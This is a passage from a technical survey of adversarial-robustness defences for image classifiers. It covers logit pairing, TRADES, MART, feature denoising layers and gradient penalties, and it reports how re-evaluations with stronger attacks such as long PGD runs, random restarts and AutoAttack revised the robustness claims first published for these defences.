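| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The networks without MeanSparse have also been tested against strong attacks. The 42.66% robust accuracy on RobustBench comes from MALT, and it is only 0.01 points lower than AutoAttack's result for the same network.

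MeanSparse was added after training, so it had no influence on the inner attack. That probably explains why it lowered these networks' robust accuracy by about half a point, while k-WTA, which was present during adversarial training, lowered robust accuracy by at least 40 points.

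## Logit pairing and its successor TRADES

Logit pairing changes only the training loss, whereas random activations, k-WTA and MeanSparse leave an extra component in the finished classifier. The added loss term penalises differences between the network's logits for two images, usually a clean image and its adversarial version.

Cascade adversarial training, which Na and colleagues proposed in 2017, was an early use of matched logits. It trained on iterative adversarial examples made on a previously trained network and single-step examples, which take less compute, made on the current one. It also penalized differences between clean and adversarial logits. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 15% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, about half the usual one. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated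 gradients in this defence. Na and colleagues had attacked their own network properly and claimed only 16% accuracy, whereas PGD adversarial training alone keeps over 70% at that budget.

### Three ways to penalise logits

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, began by changing the baseline. Instead of training only on adversarial images, they gave each batch equal numbers of clean images x and adversarial versions x′, and added the two losses. They found that these mixed batches helped to preserve clean accuracy. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) then adds a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits, written f(x) and f(x′):

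$$L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2$$

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training trains the network to classify a perturbed picture of a cat as a cat, but doesn't link the picture to the original photograph. Kannan and colleagues argued that the penalty adds this link and pushes the network towards meaningful features, such as the position of the ears.

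To see how much the pairing itself contributed, "Adversarial Logit Pairing" also tests clean logit pairing, which uses no adversarial examples. It pairs random clean images, usually from different classes, and penalises ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖². This unexpectedly seemed to make networks robust. The paper suggests that the penalty may work by keeping the logits small, so it also tests logit squeezing, which penalises ‖f(x)‖² directly. Both methods add Gaussian noise to the training images and need little more computation than ordinary training.

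On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% for mixed-batch training, 96.4% for adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and 86.4% for logit squeezing. On SVHN with a budget of 12/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 44.4% for mixed-batch training, 46.9% for ALP and 39.1% for clean logit pairing.

### How a network can lower the penalty without becoming robust

Dividing all of a network's logits by ten leaves every decision unchanged but divides a squared pairing penalty by a hundred. Take an image of class 1 that the network labels correctly until an attack turns it into class 2:

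| | Original network | Logits divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for the clean image | 6, 2, 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Logits for the adversarial image | 2, 5, 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Decisions | class 1, class 2 | class 1, class 2 |
| Pairing penalty | 25 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy, clean image | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Cross-entropy, adversarial image | 3.07 | 1.18 |

The attack succeeds on both networks, but with λ = 0.5 the total training loss falls from 15.6 to 2.1. Only the cross-entropy on the clean image penalises the change, because a network with small logits cannot assign high probability to any class.

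Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found this effect in practice. Expanding the penalty shows that it contains logit squeezing:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2 \;=\; \|f(x)\|^2 - 2\,f(x)\cdot f(x') + \|f(x')\|^2$$

Only the middle term compares the two images. In a CIFAR-10 network, ALP cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adversarial training with logit squeezing but no pairing achieved slightly more than half of ALP's gain under a ten-step PGD attack. Adding squeezing to ALP made the network less robust at every strength tried.

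The attacks that made logit pairing look strong ran for too few iterations, took steps that were too small, or started from too few points. Vanishing gradients, which stop PGD when logits are huge, weren't the problem, because the gradient stays well above zero when logits are small.

### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues' best-known result was that ALP raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD attacks from 1.5% to 27.9%. The 1.5% came from an earlier defence that used weaker adversarial training. The proper baseline is their own network trained with mixed-batch PGD but without pairing, which kept 3.9% accuracy, so they could credit pairing with a gain of 24 points. Designers of feature denoising layers later compared their results with the 27.9%.

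The budget was 16/255, and the attacks ran for at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Every attack was targeted, meaning that it aimed for one particular wrong class, either a random one or the one with the lowest predicted probability. Causing a particular error is harder than causing any error, especially with a thousand classes.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own PGD attack with random target classes until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. At the same budget of 16/255, the network labelled 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen class 98.6% of the time. When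 any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

Plots of the loss around individual test images showed why short attacks had failed. Near some images, ALP had lowered the loss and made its surface bumpier than an undefended network's. PGD needed more steps to increase the loss, but it still found an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

Engstrom and colleagues also described two ways ALP departs from the min-max objective. First, Mądry's adversarial training lowers the loss only on the images that the inner attack finds, whereas ALP also lowers it on clean images. Second, Kannan and colleagues used a targeted inner attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one, so the network may never be trained on the most damaging perturbation.

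This refutation is certain only for the released network. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied privately that their published figures came from unreleased networks. The released network was also trained with cross-entropy on clean images only, with adversarial images appearing only in the pairing term, whereas the paper had mainly recommended ALP with mixed batches of clean and adversarial images.

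### A search over step sizes and restarts

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with each logit pairing method. They searched over a grid of PGD step sizes and numbers of steps, then repeated the attack with the best setting from many random starting points. They counted an image as robust only if every run of the attack failed.

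For the methods that use no adversarial examples, the apparent robustness almost vanished:

| Dataset and method | Usual PGD settings | Larger and more steps | With many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
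| Tiny ImageNet, squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

On MNIST, the attack with the usual settings took 40 steps of size 2.55 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and the stronger attack took 200 steps of size 50. Steps that large can move a pixel across most of its permitted range and take the attack past local peaks in the loss. The results in the final column come from attacks with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. For some MNIST images, only a small share of the starting points led to an adversarial example, so an attack with a single start would usually have failed to find one.

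Even SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates a gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points, made the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing look much more robust than it was. A single run of SPSA left the network with 54.1% accuracy, whereas PGD with restarts left it with 5.0%.

ALP itself held up much better. The next table compares networks with and without it under the strongest attack, for training batches in which half or all of the images were adversarial:

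| Dataset and budget | Adversarial share of batch | Without ALP | With ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Half | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| | All | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Half | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| | All | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | Half | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| | All | 16.3% | 16.5% |

ALP raised accuracy by two to four points when half of each batch was clean, but had no clear benefit when every image was adversarial. One plausible reason is that the pairing term compensates for the smaller share of adversarial images in mixed batches. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of about two points could be due to chance.

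The case against ALP is weaker on CIFAR-10. At twice the usual budget, mixed batches with ALP also beat fully adversarial training there by almost four points, though every network scored below 11%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, fully adversarial training beat mixed batches with ALP by almost three points.

The Tiny ImageNet networks in the table trained against the least likely class. Mosbach and colleagues also tried training with an untargeted inner attack, and the results partly support Engstrom and colleagues' objection. With mixed batches and no pairing, the untargeted attack raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 17.9%. Adding ALP raised it by 2.2 points more but lowered clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%. With fully adversarial batches, training with the untargeted attack lowered robust accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%, but that network labelled only 19.6% of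 clean images correctly, so its training had probably gone wrong.

Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP did not drastically improve on adversarial training alone. They could not tell whether the small gains came from real robustness or from a loss surface that still hindered their attack.

### The defence of logit pairing on smaller datasets

Summers and Dinneen accepted that ALP had failed on ImageNet, but argued that nobody had refuted its gain on smaller datasets. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, using only adversarial images for both the baseline and ALP. They also built a combined method that separates the pairing from the squeezing and softens the training labels with label smoothing and mixup.

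| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Summers and Dinneen's combination | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Label smoothing on clean images only | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps barely changed the results for the adversarially trained networks, but switching to SPSA reduced ALP's advantage from 3.1 points to 0.7. Summers and Dinneen treated the remaining 0.7 points as a real gain, though they conceded that ALP and their combination probably mask gradients in a way that PGD cannot detect. The SPSA figures come from only 1,000 images, too few to distinguish 0.7 points from zero. SPSA had also badly overstated the robustness of Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed network, so it may have missed adversarial examples here too. Summers and Dinneen's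 combination kept a larger apparent advantage of 2.5 points, but it lowered clean accuracy from 75.8% to 68.5%.

In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) went further and asked whether strong logit squeezing and Gaussian noise could replace adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one of their squeezed networks kept 52.30% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, compared with 45.84% for Mądry's network. It also labelled 90.49% of clean images correctly, about three points more than Mądry's.

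Attacking the difference between logits for more steps erased this advantage. Accuracy was 49.73% after 20 steps, 42.36% after 100 and 40.94% after 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues conceded that their network was less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks, and its 40.94% is also below the 44.04% that Mądry's network keeps under AutoAttack. They tested nine restarts separately from the longer attacks, using the 20-step cross-entropy attack, and accuracy dropped by about two and a half points. Mosbach and colleagues reduced accuracy most by combining long attacks with many restarts, so 40.94% probably still overstates the network's robustness.

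Their CIFAR-100 results look better, with 26.0% accuracy after 200 attack steps against 16.5% for an adversarially trained network. However, that baseline had trained against an inner attack of only two steps. Summers and Dinneen's fully trained CIFAR-100 baseline, a smaller network, kept 23.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack at almost the same budget.

The main results table of Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study includes no network trained with ALP or logit squeezing. ALP's gain over fully adversarial training on CIFAR-10 remains unproven until someone tests both on the same architecture with a strong standard attack. The best available tests suggest that the gain is small.

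### TRADES as a pairing of probabilities

Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of matching a clean image with its perturbed version, but derived their loss from a formula for robust error. A network fails on an image if it gets the clean version wrong, or if it gets the clean version right but some permitted perturbation changes the decision. The second kind of failure is called boundary error, because the image lies too close to the decision boundary:

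$$\text{robust error} \;=\; \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Gradient descent cannot minimise either error directly, because both change in jumps as images cross the decision boundary. Cross-entropy can replace the clean error. For the boundary error with two classes, let the sign of a score f(x) give the decision, and let x′ be the perturbed image. The product f(x)f(x′) is negative exactly when the perturbation changes the decision. A smooth function that is at least 1 for negative products and falls towards zero for large positive ones therefore gives an upper bound on the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues proved a corresponding bound on the robust error and showed that no tighter one holds for all data distributions and classifiers.

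For more than two classes, TRADES compares the network's output probabilities p instead of the products of scores. With cross-entropy in both places, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left(-\sum_i p_i(x)\,\log p_i(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

The correct label y appears only in the first term. The second term is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed inputs, and it grows as the perturbed prediction moves away from the clean one. The proof assumes that there are two classes and that the inner maximum is found exactly. Training a deep network on ten classes with PGD satisfies neither condition, so TRADES is still a heuristic defence.

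TRADES differs from ALP mainly in its inner attack. ALP searches for a perturbed image with high classification loss, then penalises the distance between its logits and those of the clean image. Because the search does not target that distance, it may miss another permitted image whose logits are much further away. TRADES searches for the perturbation that maximises the same term the weight update then reduces, so training directly reduces an estimate of the worst case.

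When the network classifies an image correctly with near certainty, p_y(x) is almost 1 and the second term is almost the ordinary loss −log p_y(x + δ), so the TRADES attack behaves like standard PGD. The two attacks differ most on images where the network is unsure or wrong. On these images, standard PGD pushes the prediction further from the true label, whereas the TRADES attack pushes it away from the network's prediction on the unperturbed image.

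The search cannot start at the clean image, because the second term is at its minimum there and has zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, then took ten signed gradient steps of 0.007 on CIFAR-10 within a budget of 0.031.

TRADES can also lower its penalty by making the network less confident. In the earlier example with the logits 6, 2 and 1, dividing the logits by ten reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and adversarial probabilities from 2.89 to 0.04. This divergence is the second term minus a part that does not depend on the perturbation. Switching from logits to probabilities therefore does not prevent the scaling problem, and evidence for TRADES has to come from attacks.

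Virtual adversarial training, a method for learning from unlabelled images, already maximised the divergence between two predictions and then trained the network to reduce it. Kannan and colleagues had tried it as a defence on MNIST but chose ALP because it scored higher across several settings.

### What remains of TRADES under AutoAttack

The weight 1/λ controls a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 6 lowered a wide ResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, at a budget of 0.031, from 48.90% to 56.43%. Zhang and colleagues compared the 56.43% with 47.04% for PGD adversarial training on what they described as the same architecture, but the 47.04% was measured under an attack of only 20 steps.

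Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered the more robust network's accuracy to 53.08%. This drop of 3.35 points is close to the three points that Mądry's network lost, so the original comparison between the two was roughly fair. There is also little sign of masked gradients, since the gradient-free Square Attack left 59.43% accuracy, well above the 53.10% under targeted APGD.

TRADES keeps a nine-point lead over Mądry's network under AutoAttack because its boundary error is lower, 31.8% against 43.1%. This outweighs its higher clean error, 15.1% against 12.9%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, TRADES scored about 92.8% and Mądry's network 88.5%, though their architectures differed.

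PGD adversarial training alone, with early stopping, reached 53.42% in the same comparison, so it is less certain that the new loss caused the gain. TRADES outperforms the 2017 baseline, but does not clearly outperform the later, early-stopped one.

MART, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, is among the best-known descendants. It multiplies the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions by 1 − p_y(x), which gives the term more weight for images that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence. The multiplier is 0.1 for an image with a correct-class probability of 0.9, and 0.8 for one with a probability of 0.2. MART also trains the classification loss on the adversarial image, and its inner attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy instead of the divergence, as ALP's untargeted version does.

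RobustBench lists a MART network with 56.29% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That network was trained on 500,000 additional unlabelled images, so its score is not comparable with the 53.08% for TRADES. A better comparison is the network by Carmon and colleagues, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same additional images with a TRADES-style loss. It scored 59.53%, over three points more than MART. The training recipes differ in other ways, but this comparison provides no evidence that MART's reweighting improves on TRADES.

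## Feature denoising layers

Logit pairing and TRADES leave the network's architecture alone. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added layers that smooth the network's internal features, then trained the whole network with PGD on ImageNet. (The first author had also proposed the random resizing defence that EOT reduced to 0%.)

### Noise in the feature maps

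A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Xie and colleagues compared the maps that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 produced for a photograph of a digital clock and for an adversarial version with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The network labelled the adversarial version a space heater. In a map from the middle of the network, the clean image mostly activated areas with recognisable content, while the adversarial image also activated large areas unrelated to the object.

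The perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel but not the resulting change to the features. Each layer can amplify the perturbation it receives, until spurious activations outweigh those produced by the image's content.

The evidence that these layers reduce noise in the features is a set of pictures. Xie and colleagues found it hard to compare the amount of noise between networks, because adding a layer and retraining changes the scale of all the features. The case for denoising therefore depends on accuracy under attack.

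### The denoising block

Let x_i be the feature vector at position i, with one entry per map (or channel). The block computes a denoised vector y_i, multiplies it by a learned matrix W, and adds the result to the original:

$$z_i \;=\; x_i + W y_i$$

Multiplying by W is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels within each position. Adding the original x_i is a residual connection.

The best version computes y_i by non-local means, a method from image processing. It replaces each vector with a weighted average over all positions in the map:

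$$y_i \;=\; \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j, \qquad f(x_i,x_j) \;=\; e^{\,\theta(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the number of channels, θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions, and C(x) is the sum of the weights. Positions with similar features get large weights. This is nearly the same as self-attention in transformers, but it averages the features themselves instead of a learned projection of them.

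Take three positions with two channels, and leave out θ and φ. The first channel responds to the object and the second should be silent there. Positions 1 and 2 lie on the object, but an attack has added 1 to the second channel at position 2. Position 3 is background. The weights for denoising position 2 are:

| Position | Feature vector | Dot product with position 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.306 |
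| 2 | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.620 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.074 |

The weighted average is (1.85, 0.77), so the noise falls by 23% and the signal by 7%. A plain average of the three vectors would be (1.33, 1.00), which loses a third of the signal and removes no noise.

The residual connection then brings some of the noise back. If W leaves y unchanged, the block's output is (3.85, 1.77). The noise-to-signal ratio is 0.50 before the block, 0.42 after the averaging, and 0.46 in the output. Training can adjust this balance by changing W.

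Xie and colleagues also tried simpler filters. A dot-product version of non-local means uses x_i · x_j directly as the weight and divides by the number of positions, so it needs no learned parameters. A bilateral filter uses the same kinds of weights but averages only over a 3×3 neighbourhood. A mean filter takes the plain average of that neighbourhood, and a median filter takes the middle value in each channel, which removes isolated outliers. By default, they added one block at the end of each of a ResNet's four stages.

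### Adversarial training on ImageNet

The inner attack took 30 steps of size 1 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, within a budget of 16, and targeted a randomly chosen wrong class for each image. It started from a random point in 80% of batches and from the clean image in the rest. The weight updates used only adversarial images.

Training with 30 attack steps takes roughly 30 times as much computation as usual. Xie and colleagues spread the work over 128 GPUs, with 32 images on each. Training a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks took about 52 hours for 110 passes through ImageNet, and would take around nine months on a single GPU.

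### Separating the blocks from the training

The headline comparison was between 55.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD and the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had reported for ALP. All the figures below are for a budget of 16/255 and attacks with random target classes:

| Network | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ALP, Inception-v3 | 27.9% | – |
| Adversarial training alone, ResNet-101 | 49.7% | – |
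| Adversarial training alone, ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Four denoising blocks, ResNet-152 | 55.7% | 42.6% |

A different architecture and better-run adversarial training account for 24.6 of the 27.8 points between the first and last rows. The denoising blocks added 3.2 points against a 10-step attack and 3.4 against a 2,000-step attack.

Extra parameters do not explain this smaller gain. Xie and colleagues trained one network with four additional standard ResNet blocks and another with "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution but omit the filter. The null blocks had as many parameters as most of the denoising blocks, yet the networks with denoising blocks outperformed both under attacks of up to 100 steps, whichever filter they used.

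The filter does not help by itself, either. Without the 1×1 convolution, the network with non-local means kept 52.1% accuracy after ten attack steps and 36.8% after 100. The plain ResNet-152 did better, keeping 39.2% even after 2,000 steps. Without the residual connection, training failed.

The blocks also raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 62.32% to 65.30%, nearly as large a gain as under attack. The 2,000-step attack lowered the plain network's accuracy by 23.1 points and the denoising network's by 22.7, so almost all of the improvement comes from images that the network now classifies correctly before any attack. This still counts as higher robust accuracy, but it fits poorly with the idea that the blocks work by removing adversarial noise. They may just make adversarial examples easier to fit during training. In networks trained only on clean images, the blocks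 made no significant difference to clean accuracy.

Xie and colleagues report repeated runs only for ordinary training, where accuracy varied by about 0.1 points. Their results don't show how much two adversarially trained copies of the same network would differ.

"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" also reports black-box tests using the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, with perturbations of up to 32/255. An image counted as correct only if all five attacks failed on it. The plain ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, null blocks 44.1% and four non-local blocks 46.4%. Mean, median and bilateral filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the null blocks. Putting a non-local block after every residual block raised the score to 49.5%.

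A network of this last type, built on a different architecture, ResNeXt-101, won the 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up. The win shows that the whole system resisted attackers without access to its weights, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks, because the competition had no matching entry without them. In a white-box test with 100 steps, the winning network had 40.4% accuracy, about five points less than the ResNet-152 with only four blocks, although the two networks' training settings differed slightly.

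### Gradients through the blocks

Feature denoising lacks the properties that forced attackers to use BPDA or EOT against other defences. The blocks are deterministic, and the non-local version consists of multiplications, exponentials and sums, which all have exact gradients. The inner attack can therefore differentiate through the blocks during training, which avoids the weakness that made thermometer encoding and k-WTA fail.

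Going from 10 to 2,000 PGD steps lowered accuracy by 13.3 points without the denoising blocks and 13.1 points with them, so, unlike ME-Net's masking, the blocks did not slow PGD down.

But an attack can still overestimate the robustness of a differentiable network, for example when all the logits are multiplied by 100. Running 2,000 steps toward one random class also shows little about whether an attack could reach any of the other 998 wrong classes.

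### Tests with untargeted attacks

Xie and colleagues' white-box results all come from attacks with random targets. Untargeted attacks are much easier on ImageNet because many of its classes, such as dog breeds, look alike.

Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, made the most useful direct comparison while testing a new training penalty of their own. They attacked the two networks that Xie and colleagues had released, and also retrained both types at a budget of 4/255. The last column gives the share of images for which a random-target attack produced its chosen class, so lower is better for the defender:

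| Networks and budget | Denoising blocks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success of random-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, 16/255 | No | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| | Yes | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Retrained, 4/255 | No | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| | Yes | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

At 16/255, the untargeted attack reduced both networks to less than 8% accuracy. The denoising network correctly classified 12 more of the 1,000 test images than the other network, a lead of 1.2 points, but at 4/255 it classified eight fewer. These differences are small and have opposite signs, so they are not evidence of a gain.

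The comparison at 4/255 is probably more informative than the one at 16/255. Qin and colleagues suspect that 16/255 is too large a budget, because their attacked images contained visible parts of objects from other classes. However, they reconstructed the networks at 4/255 themselves, so that comparison may understate how well the denoising blocks can work.

Even the 12-image lead at 16/255 may come from the choice of attack. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal and colleagues (2019) attacked the same released networks with MultiTargeted, which aims at the highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, like the targeted parts of AutoAttack. They used 20 random starts of 200 steps for each class. The denoising network looked more robust under regular PGD with the same total number of steps, but the two networks were level under MultiTargeted.

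A one-dimensional example shows how regular PGD can miss an error that exists. Suppose an attacker can move an input left or right, and the classifier has two wrong classes. Moving left eventually causes an error, while moving right raises the score of the other wrong class but never enough to cause one. PGD that follows whichever wrong class has the higher score will fail from every starting point on the right. If half the starting points lie on each side, two random starts succeed 75% of the time, whereas aiming at each wrong class once always succeeds.

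This problem gets worse when the attacker can reach fewer wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising blocks reduce the number of reachable classes. Random targets would then be harder to hit, but no more images would be protected from every possible error. That would reconcile their result with the gain Xie and colleagues measured. Qin and colleagues' untargeted attack followed the leading wrong class in the same way. They skipped the multi-targeted version on ImageNet because trying all 1,000 labels could take days on 50 GPUs.

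Two other tests included the denoising network but had no matching network without the blocks. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) attacked the released ResNet-152 at 4/255 with untargeted PGD from 20 starting points. Choosing starting points that gave more varied outputs lowered accuracy from 43.5% to 42.3%. The network is clearly robust at this smaller budget, but adversarial training alone could explain that.

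Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, found that feature denoising was the most robust of eight ImageNet defences under untargeted white-box attacks. The other seven included ALP, JPEG compression and random resizing, but none used PGD adversarial training alone. Dong and colleagues took the result as evidence for adversarial training on ImageNet.

No decisive re-evaluation seems to exist. The direct comparisons used only about 1,000 images and one pair of networks per budget, and no AutoAttack comparison of the two released networks appears to have been published. The available evidence supports a gain of about three points against random targets, but no reliable gain when any wrong class counts as a success for the attacker. Feature denoising has not been shown to hold up under stronger attacks, nor has it been shown to do the kind of damage that k-WTA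 did.

### Later designs and smooth activations

Other researchers kept building on the blocks until at least 2021. *Enhancing Intrinsic Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pyramid Decoder* (2020) combines similar denoising layers with a module that restores the image and a classification layer with limited sensitivity to its input. *AdvFilter* (2021) puts an input filter in front of the released ResNeXt-101 and reports better results, but apparently tests it on adversarial examples generated without taking the filter into account. Such a test is weak evidence of robustness, as the results for Mixup Inference showed.

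Attention, which transformers use in every layer, is an averaging operation very similar to the one in denoising layers. Xie and colleagues tested denoising layers only as an addition to convolutional networks, so their results do not show whether attention makes a transformer more robust.

A simpler architectural change is to replace the activation function. The usual one, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), has almost the same shape, but its slope rises gradually. To test whether the jump harms adversarial training, *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) changed only the backward pass of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With ReLU in both the forward and backward passes, the network kept 33.0% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at 4/255. Using smoother gradients for either the inner attack or the weight update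 improved robustness.

Unlike most of the defences above, this component helps the inner attack find harder examples. The gain is less consistent on CIFAR-10. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), the smooth function SiLU, or Swish, improved on ReLU by 0.8 points, and by 1.13 points with additional unlabelled data. The ranking of the other functions changed between the two settings, and ReLU remained a good choice.

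In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the effect of switching from ReLU to softplus also depends on the training method. Under their multi-targeted attack at 8/255, the switch raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained wide ResNet from 46.89% to 49.79% but lowered that of a TRADES network from 50.84% to 50.53%.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also affects how ReLU compares with smooth activation functions. With a basic adversarial training recipe, ReLU beat the smooth functions in most combinations of dataset and network size. With a more advanced recipe, the smooth functions, especially SiLU, did better on CIFAR-10. A designer who changes both the activation function and the recipe therefore needs a ReLU baseline trained with the new recipe.

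## Jacobian, gradient and curvature penalties

Smooth activation functions remove the kinks in a network's response to its input, but they do not limit how steep or how curved that response is. An extra term in the training loss can do so directly. The best-known version penalises the Jacobian, a table of slopes recording how fast each logit z changes with each input value x:

$$J_{ki} \;=\; \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \|J\|_F \;=\; \sqrt{\sum_{k,i} J_{ki}^2}$$

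For CIFAR-10, the Jacobian has ten rows and 3,072 columns. Its Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F measures the overall size of its entries, and training adds a multiple of this norm to the cross-entropy. An older penalty, double backpropagation, uses only the gradient of the loss, a single row of 3,072 entries. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in 1991 to improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, which becomes expensive with 100 or 1,000 classes. Hoffman and colleagues proposed a cheaper approximation in 2019. Random projection makes such an approximation possible. If v is a list of independent normal random numbers, one per class, then a single backward pass from the weighted sum v·z gives Jᵀv, and

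$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J^{\top}v\|_2^2 \;=\; \|J\|_F^2$$

The products of different classes' slopes cancel on average, which leaves only the squares. One draw gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training steps.

### The first-order link to adversarial training

Near an image x, a straight-line estimate of the loss after a perturbation δ is

$$L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x)$$

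Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker chooses each δᵢ separately, between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε times the sign of gᵢ, which contributes ε|gᵢ| to the sum. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

where ‖g‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Penalising this norm therefore approximates adversarial training, but the perturbation in the derivation is a single signed gradient step. The penalty imitates training against that one-step attack, which left Mądry and colleagues' networks without robustness to PGD at large budgets.

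The estimate is exact when the score is linear, as in a model with two pixels and two weights. Suppose the score is s = 2x₁ − x₂, where a positive score means a correct decision. For the image (0.5, 0.4) and a budget of 0.3, the score starts at 0.6. The formula gives a worst value of 0.6 − 0.3 × (2 + 1) = −0.3, which the attacker reaches at (0.2, 0.7).

The loss is not linear, however. With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is nearly flat for large positive scores and steep for negative ones. Multiplying both weights by 20 leaves every decision the same but makes this bend much more important:

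| | Weights 2 and −1 | Weights 40 and −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after the attack | 0.6, −0.3 | 12, −6 |
| Loss on the clean image | 0.437 | 0.000006 |
| ε times the l1 norm of the gradient | 0.319 | 0.00011 |
| Estimated worst loss | 0.756 | 0.00012 |
| True worst loss | 0.854 | 6.002 |

The estimate is about 0.1 too low with the small weights and misses almost the entire loss with the large ones. Both a penalty on the loss gradient and the cross-entropy on this image would be lower for the model with large weights, so neither term discourages the network from inflating its logits. A penalty on the Jacobian has the opposite problem, because the network can lower it by shrinking its logits, as with logit pairing.

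Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, turned the first-order argument into a bound on the Jacobian. For cross-entropy and an l-infinity budget,

$$L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i \;\le\; L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_{k,i} |J_{ki}|$$

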